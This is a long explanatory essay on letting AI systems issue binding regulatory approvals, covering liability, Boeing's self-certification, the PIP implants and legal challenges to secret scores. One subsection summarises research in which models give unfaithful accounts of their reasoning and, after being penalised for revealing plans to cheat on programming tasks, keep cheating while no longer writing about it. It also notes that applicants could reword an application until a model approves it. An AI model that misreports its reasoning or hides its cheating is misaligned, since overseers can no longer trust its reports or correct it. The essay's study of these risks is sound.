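California applies the same principle to health insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed clinician with relevant expertise, not an insurer's AI, has been allowed to deny, delay or change treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. In practice, software can still approve routine requests. Insurers save money when they refuse treatment, so the law requires a person to make the decisions that insurers have the most incentive to get wrong.

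These rules make sense because a person who needs the money goes without if a machine wrongly refuses a benefit, whereas the government loses some money, which it may be able to recover, if the machine wrongly grants one. The claimant is also the only person with much at stake. Sheehy and Ng designed their Golden Rule only for decisions that allocate benefits to individuals.

### Why the rule reverses for safety

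In safety approvals, wrongly granting an application is usually more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. If a machine wrongly refuses a heart valve, the manufacturer loses sales and some patients may have to wait for a better treatment. If it wrongly approves one, patients who had no part in the application may die. Under a grant-only rule, officials would examine only the valves that the machine did not approve. That protects the applicant, who has lawyers and can appeal, but not the patients, because no official would check the machine's approvals.

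The institutions' incentives also differ. An insurer is tempted to refuse, whereas a regulator with a backlog, a deadline and an impatient industry may be tempted to approve. If the aim is to involve a person where pressure leads to mistakes, the regulator needs one for approvals.

Reversing the rule would let machines refuse applications but not approve them. Errors would come to light, because a company with a good product would have the means and motive to object to a wrongful refusal. But this would save very little work, because most applications deserve approval and people would still have to review them. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them unsafe, and a machine classifies 98% of each kind correctly.

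| | Machine may only approve | Machine may only refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products the machine decides alone | 9,310 approved | 190 refused |
| Unsafe products the machine decides alone | 10 approved | 490 refused |
| Applications left for people | 680 | 9,320 |

A machine that can approve applications but not refuse them removes 93% of the reviews but lets through ten unsafe products, while one that can only refuse removes 7%. People would have to review 9,320 applications to catch those ten products, or 932 for each one, even if they never missed an unsafe product.

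The review is therefore worthwhile only if a false approval does more than 932 times as much damage as one review costs. If a review costs \$50, the break-even damage is \$46,600. A wrongly granted benefit of a few thousand dollars does much less damage than that, and so does a solar design with an undersized busbar, provided an inspector will find it before anyone switches the system on. For a reactor, the possible damage is so large that people should review every approval, unless they are so much worse than the machine that their involvement adds errors.

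Canada's visa system already splits a single decision between software and an officer. The software may decide alone whether a tourist will go home on time, where a mistake mostly inconveniences the government. An officer has to decide whether the tourist is dangerous, because a mistake there could hurt someone else. A device regulator could likewise automate the document checks and leave the safety judgment to a person.

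## Who answers for a wrong approval?

If an official approves a dangerous heart valve, investigators can ask what they knew and why they approved it, but if software approves it, dozens of people may have contributed to the result without any of them choosing it. Patients will want an explanation and compensation, and some will want someone to lose their job. The same person doesn't have to meet all these demands, and the law provides for some of them much better than others.

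### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, whoever makes or operates a machine answers for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this rule doesn't work for machines that learn, because their makers can't predict what they will do, even in principle. It would therefore be unfair to blame the makers. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up these machines, which leaves a gap where nobody had enough control over the outcome to deserve blame. For example, an AI system might wrongly approve a heart valve. Engineers chose the system's training data and an official installed it, but nobody decided to approve the valve.

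An agency can often predict how many mistakes a model will make even if it can't predict which ones, so the responsibility gap is smaller than it looks. Suppose tests suggest that one approval in 1,000 will be wrong, and the agency head lets the model approve 10,000 products. The head has accepted about ten wrong approvals and can defend that choice to the legislature. If 80 approvals turn out to be wrong, someone should probably have noticed. Matthias's argument is strongest for errors that no reasonable testing or monitoring would have revealed.

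Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a system does not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Matthias's gap within a wider problem, in which complex technology divides tasks among many people and components. It took a royal commission to work out who had known what about Robodebt, even though the scheme used simple arithmetic.

The usual reply to Matthias is that a government can assign responsibility in advance. The law already makes some people pay for harm they couldn't control. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to compensate anyone it injures, however careful the keeper was. A statute could likewise make whoever deploys approval software responsible for all its approvals. The deployer would know the terms before the software approved anything and could decline them, which seems fairer than looking for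 a culprit afterwards.

Matthias could answer that accepting liability for an error isn't the same as deserving blame for it. That is true, but an agency head who has to explain errors and can suspend the software is more useful for preventing the next one than a programmer who deserves blame. The power to suspend is essential because without it, the agency has only decided in advance whom to blame for errors that person can't stop.

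### Albania's AI minister

Albania has formally assigned responsibility for an AI system, but the results are unclear. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. According to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, the president's decree made Rama responsible for "the creation and operation" of the virtual ministry.

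On October 8, 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a request by opposition members of parliament to annul the relevant provisions. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court mostly found that it lacked jurisdiction. The court also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, summarised in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program for processing procurement data. Since Diella is not a minister in law, the rules on who may be one don't apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

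On the court's reasoning, every contract award is still a human official's decision, whatever title the software has, but this doesn't help a losing bidder find out which official has to explain the result. A prime minister who answers for the "operation" of a whole system is unlikely to know why one road builder lost to another. The software's developers may also need oversight. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging.

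The decrees remain in force, but Diella doesn't seem to award contracts by itself yet. In November 2026, Rama still described running procurement entirely through AI as an aim (24 Orë, *Rama*, 2026). The new purchasing system he presented that month gives AI the narrower job of analysing risk (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026).

### Blame and the nearest person

When many people share responsibility, the wrong person sometimes gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

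Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Early newspaper headlines still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor "except for human failures".

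Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so the article doesn't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. But the later outcome of another of its cases largely fits Elish's argument. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An official who signs AI recommendations is in a similar position. Suppose the official signs 200 a week, or 10,000 a year, and has 12 minutes for each. If 0.5% of the recommendations wrongly favour approval, the official will be asked to approve 50 dangerous products a year. Even an official who catches half of them, which may be optimistic given the evidence on human sign-off, will sign 25 false approvals a year. If one of those products causes an accident and its file contains a clear warning on page 40,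 the official will look negligent for having missed it.

Since 1988, US federal law has generally made the government, rather than the employee, the defendant when someone sues over a federal employee's negligence at work, so the official usually wouldn't have to pay damages personally. The law doesn't protect the official's job or reputation.

Fair investigators would ask whether a careful reviewer with the same screen and the same 12 minutes would have caught the error. If not, whoever set the workload should answer for it. But officials shouldn't be immune from blame, because someone who can never get into trouble has less reason to read the whole file. Sometimes both the official and the managers are at fault, as in the VA's Philadelphia office, where managers knew how fast the employee was signing.

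### How Boeing approves its own aircraft

American aviation has the closest precedent for letting something outside a regulator issue binding safety approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design and then issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to it. The law lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to a "qualified private person" under its supervision. The practice goes back to the 1920s. It exists because regulators have never had enough engineers, and because the people who know most about a new wing usually work for the company that designed it.

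For a new design, the manufacturer proposes how it will show that each part meets the safety standards. The FAA then decides which findings of compliance its own engineers will make and which it will delegate. For a delegated finding, an authorised employee of the manufacturer reviews the tests and signs on the FAA's behalf. Until 2009, these employees generally reported directly to the FAA. Under a newer scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the company chooses them and manages them in a special unit, which the FAA (2026) describes as "an independent group within the company". At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 staff.

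Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor led new software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, late in the design process. The FAA had delegated much of the work of assessing MCAS to Boeing. An international review for the FAA and a later inspector general's report found that the agency's engineers didn't fully understand the system.

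The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

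Delegation was only part of the problem, as the committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the crashes, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### The reform and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now has to approve each new member of a design company's unit, and supervisors at airliner manufacturers face penalties if they interfere with the unit's work. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates certain safety findings for airliners, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

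In 2024, a panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs. An approver who works for the applicant will probably never be completely safe from such retaliation.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. According to the FAA, eight months of data showed comparable findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. The FAA therefore returned the task entirely to Boeing on July 20, 2026. FAA inspectors still audit the factories and expect to spend more time on problems earlier in production. Airways points out that the change covers the final certificate for each new aircraft, not approval of the designs.

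Having two approvers alternate weeks is a sensible way to compare them, and an agency could use this method to test software as an approver. But similar findings don't reveal the defects that both approvers miss, and Boeing knew the comparison was under way. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate at the time, so its own final check had passed that aircraft. Funk (2026) notes in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has since raised the production limit it set after that accident from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

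### What an AI delegate would need

Software would avoid one weakness of Boeing's unit, because no manager can threaten its pay. But it would lack several things that make delegation in aviation tolerable.

The FAA can check an engineer's training and experience before authorizing them to sign approvals, and can remove an engineer who signs carelessly. A model would have to qualify through tests on a particular kind of application, and that qualification would lapse when the vendor changed the model. Because a model can't be punished for a mistake, a named official who understands those tests would have to hold the approval authority and answer for the model's use.

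Independence from the applicant would be hard to achieve. A vendor might sell to both the regulator and the device makers. An applicant with access to the same model could also reword its application until the model approved it, without changing the product. Boeing could put pressure on the FAA's representatives, but it couldn't privately test its applications on them first.

The FAA may withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. It could use that power in 2019 because it had inspectors who could take over issuing the certificates. An agency that had dismissed its reviewers could switch off its software just as easily, but approvals would then stop.

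The FAA can reconsider a delegate's decision, either on its own initiative or at the request of anyone affected. This power is of little use if the agency doesn't know which decisions to reopen, as happened with MCAS. An AI delegate would therefore need to alert officials to anything novel in an application and to anything that had changed since they last reviewed it.

### Private certifiers and the PIP implants

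In Europe, private companies called notified bodies assess most higher-risk medical devices before sale. National authorities designate and supervise them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP collapsed, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

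TÜV replied that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it. TÜV had announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to national law whether a negligent certifier must compensate patients.

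National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected the claim in that case, but in a 2020 case it accepted that notified bodies can be liable to patients if they neglect their duties. Two French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

An AI that only read PIP's paperwork would have approved the implants too, because the paperwork was false. Its operator's liability would then depend on whether the law required anyone to look beyond the documents. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory, and it requires notified bodies to have liability insurance. An agency could demand the same insurance from an AI vendor, and the premium would roughly indicate how risky insurers consider the model.

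### Suing an American regulator

A patient injured by a wrong approval in the United States will rarely get money from the regulator. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), victims of a fire on a Boeing 707 argued that regulators had negligently certified the aircraft. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because choosing to spot-check the manufacturer's work instead of inspecting everything was a policy judgment about how to use limited staff.

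Agencies that break a specific rule are an exception. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. The family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data the law required. The Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

Under these cases, an agency's decisions about whether to use AI and how many approvals to audit would probably count as policy choices. If a regulation required the agency to test every new version and it skipped a test, an injured patient would have a better claim. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to promise "appropriate oversight" rather than bind themselves to precise safeguards, which would make them easier to sue.

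The Act also covers only the negligence of government employees, so it doesn't cover errors made by software itself, and the Supreme Court held in 1972 that it doesn't allow liability without fault. A patient would therefore have to show that an official had been careless. This leaves something close to the gap Matthias described, and making the agency pay for every harmful AI approval would require a new statute.

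### An AI clears a faulty insulin pump

Suppose a regulator lets an AI clear moderate-risk devices by itself, and a manufacturer applies to sell an insulin pump. The pump sometimes repeats a dose after losing its wireless connection. The manufacturer's test report records this in an appendix, but the main text states that the pump passed. The AI relies on the main text and clears the pump, which then injures 30 people.

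| Who | Should answer for | What investigators would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Delegating this class of device, setting the loss ratio and funding the checks | Was a pump that calculates doses suitable for automatic clearance? |
| System owner (the official who runs the AI) | Testing each version, auditing clearances and suspending the system after warnings | Did the tests include faults that appear only in an appendix? |
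| Vendor | Accurate claims about the model and prompt notice of faults and changes | Did the vendor know that the model neglected appendices? |
| Manufacturer | A safe design, an honest application, injury reports and recalls | Why did it try to sell a pump that had failed its own test? |

The manufacturer bears most of the blame here, but small changes to the facts would shift it. The vendor would be much more responsible if it had replaced the model the week before without telling anyone. If staff had reported the same mistake in six earlier files and the system owner had closed the reports, as the VA did with its evidence lists, the agency could hardly call the error unforeseeable.

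Legal liability doesn't always fall on whoever is responsible for a wrong approval. Patients can usually sue the manufacturer of a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this clearance generally doesn't block claims under state law. For a high-risk device with premarket approval, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) bars most claims that the approved design was unsafe. If such a device was wrongly approved, an injured patient could be unable to recover damages from either the manufacturer or the government.

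The Court noted in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each premarket application. The bar on state-law claims comes from a statute, so it might well survive if an AI did the review in an afternoon, but it would be harder to justify.

The vendor's position is the least settled. The vendor has no contract with the patients, and American courts haven't decided whether software counts as a product or whether a vendor to a regulator owes patients any duty. The vendor might also claim the defence that the Supreme Court created in 1988 for contractors who build military equipment to government specifications. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Patients would still struggle to show that a defect in the approval software, rather than in the pump, had caused their injuries.

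A no-fault fund could compensate patients before anyone has established who was at fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a small tax on each dose. If an AI issued 10,000 approvals a year, ten of them were wrong and each wrong one led to \$5 million of compensation, a fee of \$5,000 per approval would cover the cost. Applicants might accept that in exchange for a faster decision. But careful and careless manufacturers would pay the same flat fee, so the fund would need the right to recover its money from anyone later found to be at fault.

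## How could anyone challenge an AI's approval or refusal?

If a regulator refuses an insulin pump, the manufacturer receives a letter, knows the pump's test results and has a financial reason to appeal. A wrongful approval endangers diabetics who haven't bought the pump yet, who took no part in the decision and will probably never hear of it. Even a patient who collapses after a double dose may blame the disease rather than the pump.

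Appeals therefore reveal false refusals much more often than false approvals. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors of each kind in a year. If 40 of the wrongly refused companies appeal and win, and injuries expose five of the false approvals, the agency will know of eight times as many false refusals as false approvals. It may conclude that the AI is too strict and lower the standard for approval, or retrain the AI on the reversed decisions. Either change could let more unsafe products through.

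*Technological Due Process*, Citron's 2008 article on automated government decisions, describes the opposite bias in the American "No Fly" list. Officials might study the matching algorithm and fix it if a terrorist got onto a plane, but they probably wouldn't if it flagged a four-year-old. Correcting only one type of error tends to build a bias into the system.

### What people endangered by an approval can do now

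People who fear that an American regulator has approved something unsafe have several options, but each has a serious weakness.

| Option | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Petition the FDA to restrict or withdraw a product | Anyone | The FDA must respond within 180 days, but may just say it hasn't decided |
| Object before approval | Mostly people near a proposed reactor or building | Objectors need early notice and often an expert |
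| Sue the agency | People whom the approval has injured or is likely to injure | Many critics of an approval can't show such an injury |
| Report an injury | Patients, doctors, hospitals and manufacturers | The harm has already happened, and a report doesn't force the agency to reconsider |

The NRC has traditionally let people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor seek a hearing, though they have to identify a specific flaw in the application. Future users of an insulin pump can't object to its application, because the FDA normally keeps pending device applications confidential.

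Approvals are also hard to challenge in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion could not challenge the FDA's relaxation of restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The doctors didn't prescribe or take the drug, and the Court found no sufficient link between the FDA's decisions and any injury to them. Someone who uses a faulty pump would have a better case, but might not learn of the fault until it injured them.

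Faster approval can also remove the chance to object, as when software issues a building permit within seconds and it takes effect before a neighbour can respond. A device regulator could publish a summary of each provisional AI approval and wait two weeks for objections. Companies would dislike revealing their plans early, but they would still get a decision much sooner than from a months-long review.

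### What a challenge needs

Someone challenging a decision first needs to know that a machine made it. Otherwise an applicant may waste an appeal arguing that an official misjudged the case, when the software misread a table. The decision notice should also identify the software version, because a fault in it may affect everyone whose case that version decided. Citron found American welfare systems that ended people's benefits without warning, and others whose notices barely explained why.

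Someone challenging a decision also needs the evidence behind it. Citron would require an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind every small step in a decision and of who entered each fact. This would have helped the families whose VA letters left out most of the evidence. An audit trail works very well for a rule engine. For a language model, it can show the documents the model received and everything it wrote, but the model may not have followed any rule that could be recorded.

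Reasons need to be specific enough to answer. Abiri recommends letters that connect the facts of a case to published criteria and explain how the decision balanced competing values. A pump maker can fix or dispute a finding that "the pump repeated a dose after three of 500 lost connections", but it can do little with "insufficient evidence of safety".

The reviewer must be independent of the machine as well as the parties. Citron points out that American courts usually disqualify a hearing officer only for a personal stake, such as a financial interest, so an officer who assumes computers are right can still hear the case. Citron suggests teaching hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's findings.

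Reviewers also need the record. Abiri would guarantee them access to information about the model when the reasons for a decision depend on it. Caputo proposes that the official record include a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer more to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. Caputo's proposal would help courts judge a system as a whole, but not whether it decided a particular case correctly.

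Abiri wants short, published deadlines and says an agency's silence should not count as a denial. That protects a refused applicant. It is harder to say what should happen if an agency ignores an objection to an approval. If silence suspended the approval, a company could keep a rival's pump off the market by filing hundreds of objections. It would be safer to send unanswered objections to an outside reviewer, who could dismiss the weak ones quickly.

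Finally, a successful challenge has to change something. Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. A register might have made the pattern of tribunal rulings against Robodebt harder to ignore. Abiri also warns against appeals that are only for show, citing Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content. The board has improved transparency, but it depends on Meta to provide data and act on its advice.

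### How much process is due?

American courts decide what procedures the Constitution requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this because Eldridge had been able to respond in writing and could have a full hearing afterwards. The test weighs three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
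2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

Suppose software refuses a woman a benefit worth \$6,000, and she asks for an expert to examine the software. The money matters a great deal to her, so the first factor favours her. For the second, suppose the examination has a 50% chance of finding a fault that caused the refusal, which makes it worth \$3,000 to her on average. But the third factor seems decisive if the expert costs \$60,000.

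Citron argues that this calculation leaves out almost all the benefit, because correcting the software also helps everyone else it would have wrongly refused. Let $C$ be the cost of the examination, $q$ the chance that it finds a fault the agency can correct, $n$ the number of people the fault would otherwise harm and $v$ the average loss to each. The examination is worth its cost if

$$qnv > C.$$

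With the figures above, that is true if the fault would affect more than 20 people. An error in a state's benefits software could easily affect thousands.

Each hearing before a person costs money. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court didn't require full hearings for nine students whom their schools had briefly suspended, partly because schools would have had to hold one in every similar case. By contrast, once a program has been corrected, the next claimant doesn't need a new expert. Citron's argument is strongest for rule engines, since a programmer can correct one faulty condition. An agency may be unable to correct a single mistake in a language model this way, and retraining the model could introduce new errors.

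For safety approvals, the test offers little protection to the people at risk. It applies when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property, but a faulty pump that harms patients is a private company's product. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's authority to receive certain public funds. The withdrawal could force them to move, but the Court considered that effect indirect. A manufacturer refused a licence may not have a constitutional claim either, if it never had a right to the licence, but legislation usually gives it some form of review.

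A legislature could still use the three factors as a guide, and they would favour strong safeguards. Patients may die, errors can affect thousands of them, and one investigation can protect them all. But no patient will ask for that investigation before the harm occurs, so the law would have to assign it to someone.

Many American states already pay an advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. A similar office could argue against a sample of AI approvals. If it contested 100 of 10,000 approvals a year at \$5,000 each, the cost would be \$50 per approval, averaged over all 10,000. The office should choose some cases at random and others because of injury reports or tips from staff. To do much more than petition the agency, it would need access to the confidential files and the power to make the agency reconsider.

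### Secret scores in court

People who have challenged scores produced by secret methods have had mixed results. Eric Loomis objected to his prison sentence because the judge had considered COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. The company that owned COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't see how it weighed the facts about him.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. He had received the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

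Being able to correct the inputs without knowing how they affect the result is a weak way to contest a decision. If Loomis had found that the number of arrests should be 11, he could have corrected it, but he wouldn't have known whether that would change his risk category. He and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The presentence report must also include warnings that the method is secret, that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) adds that the developer hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing. A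 judge may be more cautious after reading these warnings but still can't tell from them how far to discount a particular score.

The court allowed the score only as one factor among several, so its reasoning gives little support for using an AI whose output is the decision. In Houston, a secret score came much closer to being the decision. The school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the statewide average. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

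According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or the district. The district never audited the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the code. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone.

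The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, finding that the evidence "amply supports" it. The judge also suggested that the district could respect the trade secret by no longer using secret scores in such decisions. The two sides settled, so there was no final ruling. Education Week (2017) reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores and to pay \$237,000 in legal fees. The district also agreed to set up a panel including teachers to advise on appraisals, according to the AFT, a teachers' union.

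Loomis could at least check facts about his own past. A Houston teacher's score also depended on the test results of other teachers' students, which no individual teacher could verify. A company would face the same problem if an AI judged its new pump by comparing it with rival companies' confidential applications.

European law now goes further. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

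The explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The Court suggested it might be sufficient to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

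This compromise is better than Wisconsin's because someone outside the company can examine the secret. But an Austrian court ruled for the woman in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the judgment. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not cover companies or their future customers.

An agency could still adopt the Court's suggestion for approvals by publishing the facts that would have led the AI to refuse the pump, such as a single repeated dose in testing. An engineer or former employee who knew that one of those facts was true could then make a precise objection.

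### Are the AI's reasons its real ones?

A clear explanation is of limited use if it has little to do with how the AI reached its decision. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

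Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don’t Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

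Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found signs of such rationalisation in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. The same version of Claude had failed to mention most of the hints in the other experiment, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another.

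A model's written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had great difficulty hiding their intentions on tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. This is encouraging for complicated tasks such as assessing a clinical trial. But a model can favour a famous manufacturer without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may never mention that bias.

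Training models to give acceptable reasons can teach them to hide their real ones. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. An agency that rewarded its AI for writing memos that courts accepted might have the same problem.

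These experiments used models that are now out of date, so an agency would have to test its own.

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and government lawyers can't defend it later with new ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. If an AI decides first and writes its justification in response to a second request, the justification is after the fact, even if it comes only a moment later.

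Officials also rationalise, and courts rarely investigate what they were thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court presumed that decision-makers are people of "conscience and intellectual discipline". We have no good basis for presuming this about a language model. However, an agency can run experiments on a model that it could never run on an official.

For example, the agency could run 1,000 past applications twice with no changes, then run them again with a different manufacturer's name. If 2% of the decisions differ between the identical runs and 5% differ when the name changes, the name probably affects the decisions, even if the memos don't mention it. The agency could then show a court evidence of what influenced the decisions, as well as the AI's account.

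A better design would have the AI record a finding on each approval condition, with the passage that supports it, and have a rule engine approve the pump only if every finding was favourable. The findings would then be the actual grounds for the decision. The AI might still have reached one of them for a hidden reason, but a reviewer could check each finding against the cited test. This design would be much harder to apply to decisions that require an overall judgment.

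### Disclosure and gaming

Agencies often object that applicants will exploit whatever they learn about a system. The FDA gives a similar reason for withholding PREDICT's risk scores from importers. The objection is strongest when the software relies on clues to safety rather than on safety itself. For example, a company that learns the AI is more likely to approve reports written in a certain style can have its report rewritten without making its pump any safer. Other requirements are harder to exploit. If the pump must never repeat a dose, the company can pass only by building a safe pump or by lying.

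An agency should publish the conditions for approval and keep secret only the details that would help someone pass without meeting them. SolarAPP+ can check designs against public electrical codes because knowing the code helps installers comply with it. If an AI's decisions would become unreliable once applicants understood them, that is a reason to doubt that the AI should approve anything dangerous.

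Citron recommends making the source code of most government systems public, with exceptions such as the No Fly list. That would help people challenge a rule engine's decisions, although Citron acknowledges that deciphering the code can be slow and expensive. People would learn much less from a language model's code, and applicants could use a public copy of the model to test drafts of their applications. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, propose instead that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy.

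Independent reviewers could have similar access under a duty of confidentiality. They would need to run the model on altered applications as well as read documents about it, because the experiments on written reasoning show that a model's own account of its reasoning can be misleading. The reviewers could then publish their conclusions without revealing the test cases or a company's designs.

When access is confidential, the challenger has to trust someone else to notice the problem. A lawyer who hasn't seen the evidence can't suggest what to look for. EU rules for trade secret lawsuits ease this problem by letting at least one person from each side, along with that side's lawyers, see the restricted material. A patients' group challenging an approval could similarly nominate an engineer to examine the model and the application in confidence, so that the agency doesn't choose everyone who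 scrutinizes its decision.

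## What tests, limits and overrides would a binding AI approver need?

An agency should start by listing what the software may approve, because an accuracy figure means little until the agency has settled which cases it covers. The agency can then test the software without giving it any power to approve cases, hand over decisions in stages and make sure people can still stop it.

### Limiting what it may approve

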